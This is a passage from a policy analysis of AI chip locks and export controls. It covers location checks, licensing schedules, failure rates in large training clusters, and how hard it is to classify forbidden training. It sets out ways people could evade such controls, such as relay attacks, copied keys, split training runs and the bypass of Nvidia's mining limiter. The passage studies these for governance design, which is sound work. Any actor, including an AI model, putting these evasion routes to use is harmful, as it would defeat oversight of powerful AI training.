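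The results are too imprecise to identify a building and may not show which side of a border a chip is on. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If smugglers copied the key onto a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in the chip's place.

Basic versions already work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and says Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology, which uses delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Manufacturers could add secure, automated checks to chips through a firmware update.

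### What Nvidia now requires

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out computers for AI, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. A leading developer might use about that many to train one model, based on 2025 figures from O'Gara and colleagues.

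EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines data from the servers with measurements of communication delay. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 so that customers could monitor their chips' performance across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the company confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

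Nvidia's announcement describes a reporting tool and mentions no way of stopping a chip. If someone moved a chip to a forbidden country, the software might report the new location or stop reporting. An inspector could then investigate, but the chip would keep running. Under Petrie's design, a chip that lost contact would eventually stop running.

A smuggler has no reason to run the software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smuggling happens. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes him as saying that computers containing the company's chips "are being smuggled".

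The requirement can still help catch a customer who passes chips on. If a provider bought 5,000 chips and can account for only 4,000, auditors know to ask about the other 1,000. How well this works depends on how good the sales records are and whether anyone follows up.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would extend location checks to many more chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

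The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition broad enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic visits by auditors would count, so the department could meet the requirement without changing the chips.

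Rehman objects that an owner who knows when a periodic visit is due can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long to wait, given how fast AI is advancing.

The strictest option in the bill would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online, but even this would only help officials find the chip. The bill's supporters describe its purpose the same way. Senator Elizabeth Warren said any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

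People in the industry have disagreed about whether chip tracking can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that assurance in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

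Foster wants the bill to pass, and this account is one person's memory of private conversations. But Nvidia's conduct since then supports it. The company requires customers to run location software and has it working on more than 100,000 chips, so it evidently thinks some form of tracking is practical.

The association's doubts are more reasonable if "feasible" means catching people who are trying to hide. Cooperative customers run Nvidia's software, but that doesn't show the checks would work against a smuggler with money and technical skill.

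### Turning a location check into a lock

Location checking would become part of a lock if an authoriser refused licences to chips that failed the check. O'Gara and colleagues mention the possibility of deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Today a slow reply to the check may lead to a question from an auditor, but with a lock it could stop a permitted training run.

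*5G CATS* (November 2026) examines whether a chip can prove its location over the 5G mobile network precisely enough to expose a relay "without disabling honest chips". In a relay, someone sets up equipment at the approved site and forwards the messages through a fibre cable to a chip hidden elsewhere. This adds delay, which the check has to distinguish from the ordinary variation in an honest chip's reply times.

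The verifier has to allow for the slowest legitimate reply, and each millisecond of allowance lets an attacker hide the chip about 100 kilometres farther away. Ordinary 5G is a poor choice because its delays depend mostly on when the network schedules each transmission. *5G CATS* uses a service designed for fast, dependable messages. In simulation, this reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometres of fibre, and the check rejected every reply sent through a 300-kilometre relay.

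The scheme is closer to a true lock than Nvidia's software is, but these results come from a simulation rather than a test on a real chip. Another kind of lock would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it began. No prototype of it existed in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

*5G CATS* also judges a chip by its misses over a series of checks rather than by a single late reply. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest chip replies late in 1% of checks and a relayed chip in 90%. A lock that stopped a chip after one late reply would wrongly stop an honest chip once in every 100 checks. A lock that waited for three late replies in a row would stop an honest chip in only one in a million sets of three checks, and a relayed chip in 73% of them. A relayed chip that got through would face more checks soon afterwards.

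The one-in-a-million figure assumes that late replies are independent. A fault at a mobile mast could delay every reply for an hour, and the lock might then stop all the compliant chips the mast served.

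## How often would a chip lock stop permitted training?

A lock that runs on licences can stop an honest owner's chips if a cut cable, a crashed server or an expired certificate keeps the next licence from arriving. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, because no such lock is in use. But simple arithmetic shows what the rate would depend on, and past failures of large training runs and other licensing systems suggest some figures.

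### Outages and halts

Suppose a regulator licenses chips for a week at a time, and the chips run at full speed. The expiry times are staggered, so one seventh of the licences run out each day. If the licensing service fails for a day, the 14% of chips whose licences run out that day will stop. In general, with a licence period *L*, an outage of length *D* stops a share *D*/*L* of the chips, or all of them if *D* is at least *L*.

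Suppose the service works, but the regulator wants the chips to stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for dangerous training runs, with offline licensing as one way to build it. When the regulator stops issuing licences, one seventh of the chips stop on the first day and the last stop after a week. In that week, 100,000 H100s could still do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30% of the former US threshold for reporting a training run.

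With one-day licences, a halt takes at most a day, and the computation chips can still do before they stop falls to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But a one-day outage would also stop every chip. Longer licences would let chips keep running through such an outage, but would also let them run for longer after a halt is ordered.

Owners can keep chips running through short outages by renewing early. If they top up each chip to a full week's allowance when half is left, every chip always has at least three and a half days left, and a one-day outage stops none of them. But a decision to halt the chips also stops none of them for the first three and a half days. The average chip runs for five and a quarter days after the decision, compared with three and a half if owners renew only at expiry.

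| Full allowance | When owners renew | Chips stopped by a one-day outage | When chips stop after a decision to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | At expiry | 14% | Between 0 and 7 days |
| 7 days | At half-life | None | Between 3.5 and 7 days |
| 2 days | At half-life | None | Between 1 and 2 days |
| 1 day | At expiry | All | Between 0 and 1 day |
| 1 day | At half-life | All | Between 12 hours and 1 day |

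Petrie's security blocks add each new licence to whatever allowance remains. An owner who loaded a week's licence with half a week left would therefore have a week and a half of allowance. The regulator would have to issue half-week licences for these renewals to keep the maximum at a week.

More frequent renewals would shorten the time a halt takes. If owners topped up every hour to an allowance of 25 hours, the chips would survive any one-day outage and a halt would be complete within 25 hours. No schedule that survives a one-day outage can guarantee a halt in less than a day, because chips that can run for a day without hearing from the regulator can also run for a day after it decides to stop them.

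A backup way of delivering licences would ease the conflict. Petrie suggests handling network failures with licences that last for days, backed up by satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. If a backup shortened the longest likely outage from three days to one, the regulator could safely cut the reserve to one day too, and a halt would take effect two days sooner.

A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping, an option O'Gara and colleagues include. This would help an owner whose chips work separately, but it would help less in a large training run, where the other chips have to wait for the slowest. Slowing down would also help a thief, since 10,000 stolen chips running at a tenth of their speed can do the work of 1,000 at full speed.

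### Restarts during an outage

A long licence does not protect a chip that loses power while the licensing service is down. In Petrie's off-switch, every block's allowance resets to zero when the chip powers on, so the chip stays stopped until the service returns. A single power failure may both switch off the chips and cut the building's connection to the regulator.

Power failures happen in training clusters. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model it trained this year, the developer Reflection says that several power events made its entire fleet of chips unusable.

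An earlier firmware design handles restarts better. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under a week. Turning off the chip loses whatever remains of the current licence, but the owner can store several licences on the chip in advance, and it loads the next one after a restart. The main version of the later off-switch doesn't allow this. Each licence must match a random number that the block has just generated, so a licence obtained before the restart no longer works.

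Stored licences weaken a halt, because an owner with ten spare weekly licences could ignore it for ten weeks. Petrie proposes making owners prove that their chips have used their old licences before receiving more.

The hardware may also limit how short a licence can be. The firmware could prevent reuse by permanently changing one bit of secure memory for each licence, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of free bits. If a chip had 100 and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover at least 18 days, even if the regulator wanted to be able to halt the chip within a day.

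Nvidia takes the opposite approach to restarts when it licenses software that lets several virtual machines share a chip. According to its *Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine starts at full capability and loses performance over time if it can't obtain a licence. Nvidia's documentation for one version puts the first slowdown at 20 minutes, and after 24 hours the functions that AI software relies on stop working. Paying customers can start work during a brief licensing outage. But the time is counted from when the machine boots, so the same rule on a chip lock would let a thief train at full speed by restarting every 20 minutes.

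### Ten thousand blocks in one chip

Even if every licence arrives on time, the lock's circuits can fail. A chip with 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks works only if every block works. If each block fails with probability *q*, the share of chips lost is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If one block in 10,000 fails, the manufacturer loses 63% of its chips, the same result as for the telephone exchange with 10,000 relay contacts. If one in 100,000 fails, it loses about 10%. To lose only 1%, it needs a block failure rate of about one in a million.

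That rate is less demanding than it sounds, because the blocks take up only about 0.5% of the chip. If manufacturing flaws fall evenly across the silicon and the average chip has one, about 0.5% of chips will have a flaw in a block. Factory testing would catch most of these, so the manufacturer would lose those chips, but they would not interrupt anyone's training run.

Only failures after sale stop permitted training. Petrie suggests that blocks could contain detectors for voltage attacks that reset the allowance when triggered. Suppose each detector gave a false alarm once in a million years. A chip with 10,000 of them would have a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would have nearly three a day. A real dip in the power supply could trigger thousands of detectors at once.

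Spare circuits would allow each block to have a higher failure rate. The designer could put two blocks in parallel at each point, so that either could allow the operation. If the blocks failed independently, each could fail once in 1,000 times and both would still fail together only once in a million. This would take 20,000 blocks, or about 1% of the chip. An attacker would also need to defeat only one of the two blocks at each point.

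Another option is to divide the chip into sections and include spares, much as manufacturers already switch off faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest. Suppose there are 100 sections with 100 blocks each, and the chip needs any 98 sections to run. If each block had a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing, the manufacturer would lose only about 1% of chips. That failure rate is more than 40 times what it could accept without spares. The spares help an attacker little as long as the chip cannot run on fewer than 98 sections. If it could run on 50, an attacker who defeated the blocks in half the sections could use half the chip.

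### One chip in a cluster of 100,000

Suppose a finished lock has a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly stopping its chip. The owner of a single chip would wait 1,000 years, on average, for a false block. A cluster of 100,000 chips would average 100 false blocks a year, or one every 3.65 days.

One stopped chip can hold up all the others, because large training runs usually proceed in steps. In each step, every chip works on its part of the calculation, and the chips combine their results before the next step begins. Most large systems therefore need every chip to be working at the same time, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by engineers at Meta.

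After a failure, the run can resume from its latest checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model and everything else needed to continue. The operators replace the faulty chip, load the checkpoint and repeat whatever work came after it. Meta's system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart. A failure at a random moment that forced a return to the last checkpoint would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, plus the time needed to restart.

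Restarting a training run can take longer than redoing the work lost since the last checkpoint. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 chips, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. After a failure, the median time before the run completed a new step was under ten minutes, but getting back to full speed took much longer, so a typical restart set the run back about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before returning to full speed.

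Beam needed 103 such recoveries in 21.9 days. With a false-block rate of 0.1% a year, a lock would have added about 0.4.

The other published figures are similar after adjusting for cluster size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 recent Nvidia chips, and cites Meta's older figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days for Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate for 100,000 chips at one failure every 18 minutes.

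| Cluster | Chips | One interruption every | Interruptions a year per 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | Up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 17 |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 2026 | 504 | 3.2 days | 22 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 | 5.1 hours | 28 |
| Meta's estimate, 2026 | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 29 |
| Lock with a 0.1% false-block rate | 100,000 | 3.65 days | 0.1 |

These sources count interruptions slightly differently, but the rates they report are so far above the lock's assumed rate that the differences don't matter. At 100,000 chips, the lock would have to fail about 290 times as often as assumed to cause as many interruptions as everything else combined.

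Ordinary failures are frequent because there are so many parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, cites an estimate that even if each network cable lasted five years on average, cable failures alone would probably make a job on 100,000 chips fail within half an hour. Developers already have to design for such failures, and the same measures would help with a faulty lock.

Meta's engineers found that restarting everything took about ten minutes at this scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left only eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. So they divided the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the delay per failure to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. Such a system would lose very little training time if a single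 chip were wrongly locked.

A licensing outage is more serious, because it affects chips in every group. Staggering the expiry dates makes an outage more likely to stop the run, although it limits the damage when chips work separately. If 100,000 chips have week-long licences that owners renew only at expiry, one licence runs out every six seconds, so almost any outage will stop some chip that the run needs. If all the licences ran out together, a one-day outage would stop the run only if it covered the moment of renewal, a one-in-seven chance.

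With Meta's arrangement, an owner could instead give all the chips in a group the same expiry time and stagger the groups. If there were 14 groups, a one-day outage would stop about two of them, and the other 12 could keep training. A decision to halt would still take up to a week to take full effect. Early renewal would work with any of these schedules, as long as the outage was shorter than the reserve.

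### When a certificate expires

Expired credentials already interrupt training without any chip lock. During Beam's training, the credentials that identified the job to other systems expired and crashed the run. Reflection wrote a fix that would retry the request, but not in time for the software release, so engineers had to add it during the run.

Two larger failures show that a single expiry date can cause widespread problems. Both involved a digital certificate, a signed file used to authenticate a key or a piece of software until a fixed date.

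On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that mobile networks used to manage customers' connections as they moved around, and the software stopped working. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, says the failure affected all 25 million direct customers of the operator O2 and people on other networks that used O2's equipment. It took about 12 hours to identify a fix and almost 23 to restore full service, partly because reconnecting everyone at once might have overloaded the network.

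Nine minutes after O2's failure began, SoftBank's network in Japan failed too. Packt Hub quotes the company as saying that the fault affected all of its Ericsson packet-switching machines, in both Tokyo and Osaka. Having two centres did not help, because both ran software with the same expired certificate. SoftBank restored service in under four and a half hours. The Mac Observer's *Expired Ericsson Certificates Caused Major Network Outage* reports that networks in nine other countries were also affected. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traces the fault to two versions of the software.

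O2 had tested the software before using it, but its tests were not designed to find a problem like this, and nobody had told the company that the certificate was built into the code. Ofcom concluded that O2 could not reasonably have done more.

The second failure came from a safeguard much closer in purpose to a chip lock. To keep out malicious add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, Firefox runs only those with a valid signature from its maker, Mozilla. On 4 May 2019 a certificate behind nearly all of those signatures expired, and most of the browser's roughly 15,000 add-ons became invalid. The signature check worked as designed, and it blocked software that Mozilla had approved.

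Mozilla knew in advance when its certificate would expire. According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), staff had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it, but had not foreseen that add-ons would stop working for millions of people. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) attributes the failure to a misunderstanding about which certificates the browser checked and a test plan that did not cover expiry.

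Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so the checks worked like staggered licences. If they were evenly spread, about 38% of users would have lost their add-ons in the first nine hours. Mozilla used the delay to send out an update that suspended the checks, so that users whose add-ons still worked could keep them. For a while, Mozilla accepted a greater risk from malicious add-ons to keep the permitted ones running.

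Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains why the repair was slow. The master key needed to issue a new certificate was kept offline in a secure place to protect it from thieves, so an engineer had to drive there. The first attempts produced the wrong certificate, and testing each one took an hour or two. A fix was ready in just under nine hours but took another six to twelve hours to reach most users. Some people also lost data stored with their add-ons.

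If a chip licensing service took as long to recover as O2's network, 96% of chips on one-day licences would stop, assuming staggered expiry and no early renewal. With week-long licences, 14% would stop. If those licences were renewed halfway through, none would stop, because every chip would have at least three and a half days left when the outage began. The Firefox repair would also fit easily within that time.

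A reserve helps only if a chip can keep using an allowance it has already accepted. Firefox kept rechecking old signatures, so add-ons that had worked for years failed at their next check. Petrie's off-switch checks a licence only when the licence arrives, and doesn't depend on a calendar date. An expired certificate on the authoriser's servers could still stop new licences, but the owner would have until the allowance ran out to get the servers repaired, unless the chips lost power first.

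## Can a chip lock tell forbidden training from permitted training?

A PAL only has to check whether someone has entered the right code. A nuclear weapon does one thing, so the official who releases the code knows what the weapon will do once it is unlocked. An AI chip can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. A lock that enforces a rule about training therefore has to check both that someone gave permission (authorisation) and that the computation is of the kind they permitted (classification).

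In Petrie's off-switch, each security block checks a licence's signature and then allows a set number of operations, whatever they are for. An owner who obtained a licence to run a chatbot could use it to train a new model, and every block would still work as designed. Petrie treats how an authoriser decides whom to license as outside the scope of the design, and leaves licences for particular workloads to future work.

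*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a regulator that renews a chip's licence only if samples of the chip's memory match the work its owner declared. But a forbidden run could continue until the licence ran out. A stricter arrangement, workload approval, would require a regulator to approve each job before it started. Any change to a job might then need approval too. When expired credentials crashed the Beam training run, Reflection's engineers had to add new code partway through. Under workload approval, the run might have had to wait for a regulator to read that code.

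Either arrangement needs a definition of forbidden training. Ideally the rule would ban dangerous training, but a chip can't measure danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger, because people don't yet understand the dangers well enough to write a workable rule about them directly.

### Limits on total computation

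A chip can count its own operations, but its count doesn't show how large the whole training run is. After a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s, each chip would show the same count as one that had spent 12 days answering questions at full speed. Looking at individual operations doesn't help much either, because training and other AI work use the same basic arithmetic.

One answer is compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre shows what most of its chips were doing, so that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the limit for a training run is 10²⁵, the operator has to account for at least 61% of the month's work. But a developer could spread a forbidden run over a year, and to rule that out the operator has to account for about 97% of the year's work. With a limit of 10²⁴, the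 figure for a year rises to 99.7%.

An honest operator might miss these targets because records were lost, or because some work is too secret to show an inspector. A lock that acted on the shortfall would stop permitted jobs. The counts are also inexact. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they do more operations than a job strictly needs, and a dishonest operator might use the difference to hide other work.

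### Where to set the limit

Lowering the limit reduces false releases and increases false blocks, just as adding a switch in series does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes three possible levels for a limit: above all existing models, at the current frontier, or below it. The lowest level gives the largest margin of safety but is also the most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the three levels at 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations, and warns that models at 10²⁵ might already have dangerous abilities.

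Existing laws use such limits without stopping anyone's chips. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. If the model is harmless, the developer has done some unnecessary work, whereas a chip lock enforcing the same limit would have kept the developer from finishing the training.

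A limit on computation can't block harmful jobs while allowing harmless ones if the harmless jobs need more computation. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computation needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, based on real cases, with small AI models. Puri also measured the computation used by several ordinary jobs, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls. Every ordinary job needed more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop all the ordinary jobs too.

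Those campaigns use small models that already exist. Limits on large training runs address a different worry, that much bigger models will have dangerous new abilities. The jobs forbidden for that reason are the ones that need the most computation, so a limit misclassifies jobs less often.

### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on computation becomes less accurate over time. Ordinary training runs grow, so more of them exceed it. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so more dangerous runs may fit below it. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years.

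Puri found that the smallest open model able to reach a particular score on a set of standard tests shrank about tenfold in a year. Some of that drop may reflect developers tuning their models to the tests, but only a large error would remove the trend.

Developers can also build on earlier models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A rule that counted each run separately would leave out the computation used to train the earlier model.

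Counting the earlier runs toward the limit would create the opposite problem. If a freely available model had taken 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a student who adjusted it slightly would already exceed a limit of 10²⁵.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, accept that technical limits are always imperfect but think they can still work. They argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so the most capable models should still come from the largest runs. Those developers can then use their models to build defences against what smaller models can do. A limit would therefore only have to keep up with the frontier, and countries would renegotiate it as the technology changed.

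This argument is most convincing for dangers that come from being ahead of everyone else, such as a sudden military advantage. It is weaker for dangers such as help with making a biological weapon, because that help remains just as harmful after better models appear, unless defences arrive in time.

### Computation after training

A trained model can often do better if it uses more computation to answer each question, such as by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ operations of training might require only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation when answering. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would stop the first training run and allow the second. Ansari reviewed the limits in EU law, the revoked US order and British guidance, and found that none imposes duties based on the computation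 used to run a trained model, called inference.

Counting inference as well would lead to other mistakes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference takes about four times as much computation as training, and predicts that its share will grow. The paper recommends counting both when measuring what a model can do. But a lock that counted both would mostly be counting ordinary use. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train, heavy use could push it past a combined limit of 2 × 10²⁵ without any further training.

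### Limits on clusters and connections

A rule could instead restrict how many chips work together. This would block approved training runs and other permitted jobs that need a large cluster, unless someone granted an exception. It could also allow a forbidden run that was split among several smaller clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could split large runs among many small sites at a higher cost, and that rules for registering clusters therefore need to be tighter.

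Developers can have legitimate reasons to split a training run across data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that leading developers have already done so, including OpenAI for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. They expect more of this because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. A lock that treated connections between sites as a sign of evasion would stop those runs too. Kryś and colleagues also stress that splitting a run does not reduce the computation it needs. A limit on total computation could still work if someone could identify all the parts and add them up.

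*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between chips, especially promising. In one example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection is enough for a model to answer questions, because only text has to enter and leave the group. Training a model across many groups requires moving far more data, because the groups have to share updates to the model's internal numbers. The slow connection would therefore hold up such training, and inspectors would not have to read the owner's code.

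The method depends on forbidden training needing to move much more data than permitted work does. Images and video contain much more data than text, so a strict limit could also block permitted services that handle them. Kryś and colleagues describe new training methods that reduce communication between copies of a model, often by as much as 500 times. A regulator who lowered the limit to match would block more permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

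### Recognising training from outside

Training can also leave traces in a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Programs called classifiers can sort jobs by these measurements, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites some that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. This result applies to cloud data centres whose users cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people trying to disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published false-positive rates for detection based on it.

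Training may also become harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a trained model, the model attempts many tasks and is then adjusted according to the results. Much of the computation in these attempts is the same as in ordinary use. Even with a perfect detector of training, a regulator would still have to decide which training to forbid.

An inspector could make forbidden training harder to disguise by examining an approved job's code once and recording its normal pattern of power use and traffic. After that, the inspector would only check that the pattern stayed the same. But an innocent change, such as a new model or a software update, could also alter the pattern. If the lock shut off the chips after every change, they would be unusable until the inspector returned.

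An even stricter option is an allow list, which lets chips run only code an authority has approved, such as the code for one model to answer questions on one type of server. This would make it hard to start a forbidden run, but it would also block all new code until the authority approved it. Research would suffer most, because researchers constantly try new code.

### When forbidden jobs are rare

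Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if forbidden jobs are rare. If 10 out of a million jobs are forbidden, a test that is right 99% of the time for both kinds will flag about 10 forbidden jobs. It will also flag 1% of the permitted jobs, or about 10,000, so only about one in 1,000 flagged jobs will be forbidden.

| Test | Jobs tested | Permitted jobs flagged | Forbidden jobs flagged |
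|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 9 or 10 |
| Right 99% of the time | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | About 10 |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 10 |
| Right 99.999% of the time | 1,000,000 | 10 | About 10 |
| Right 99% of the time, largest jobs only | 1,000 | 10 | About 10 |

A PAL largely avoids this problem because a wrong code almost never matches the right one by chance.

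If one person can inspect a flagged job in a day, a staff of 40 could inspect 10,000 of them in about a year, which might be affordable. But if each flag stops the chips, the lock interrupts 10,000 permitted jobs to catch 10 forbidden ones.

A second test could check the flagged jobs. If it were also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only about 100 permitted jobs would still be flagged. In practice, a job unusual enough to cause a mistake in one test may well cause a mistake in the other.

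The regulator could also ignore jobs too small to matter. The last row of the table assumes that all 10 forbidden jobs are among the 1,000 largest. The 99% test then flags only about 10 permitted jobs, as few as a 99.999% test of all million jobs would. This is a good reason to use a computation limit as a first filter, even if it is a poor definition of danger. Ansari and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* both describe this as its proper role. But if a developer splits a forbidden run into small jobs, the regulator has to search all million jobs to find it.

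### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips with a lock that had to classify computations. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, and many people wanted them for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners earned coins by running enormous numbers of calculations. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to deter miners so that more cards would go to gamers.

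The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, on 16 March, Tyson (2021) reported in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* that a test version of Nvidia's own driver, the software that operates the card, removed the limit. Nvidia withdrew the driver, which it said had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (TechRadar, *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*).

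From May 2021 Nvidia put a revised limiter on most cards in the same series. The mining software company NiceHash restored mining to 70% of full speed in August 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). On 7 May 2022, NiceHash said it could fully unlock some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported. TechPowerUp lists only two models as exceptions to the full unlock. NiceHash reached 90% on those two soon afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

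Nvidia's classification problem was easier than a regulator's would be, because Ethereum miners all had to do the same published calculation, whereas developers can train a model in many different ways. Nvidia's limiter checked for only that calculation, so it was unlikely to slow down games, but it didn't stop people from mining other coins. Tyson notes that some early claims that the limiter had been broken came from people who were mining a different coin.

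It took about a year for anyone to fully unlock the revised limiter, but that is a poor guide to how long a lock built into an AI chip's circuits would last. Nvidia's limiter relied partly on software, and anyone could buy a card and experiment with it. The accidental release is more relevant to chip locks. However well manufacturers design a lock, they may need unlocked versions for testing, and an employee can release one by mistake. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called the incident an example of how software security is only as strong as its weakest link.

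### Tampering and chips without locks

Forbidden training can also go ahead if someone has disabled the lock or the chip never had one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded groups might attack some chips physically, and a state with a specialised laboratory could go further. But altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. The greater danger is that a state might secretly weaken the design or the manufacturing process, giving a whole production run the same flaw.

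Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If 10,000 were compromised, which is the scale of theft that Petrie's lock is meant to stop, the chance would be more than 99.99%, but inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw.

Even a perfect lock has no effect on chips made without it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure and limit their own computation, and that these would take four more years to become widespread. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and hope that owners would return some to have locks added.

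Older, unlocked chips would gradually matter less. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked ones would supply only about 4% of the total after four years. But they could still do as much computation as before, and better algorithms would let their owners achieve more with it. A country that makes its own chips could also keep producing them without locks.

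### Flawed cryptography

Licences work only if nobody but the authoriser can produce a valid signature, because the lock would accept a licence with a forged signature as genuine. Al Ramiah and colleagues name forged licences as a key risk.

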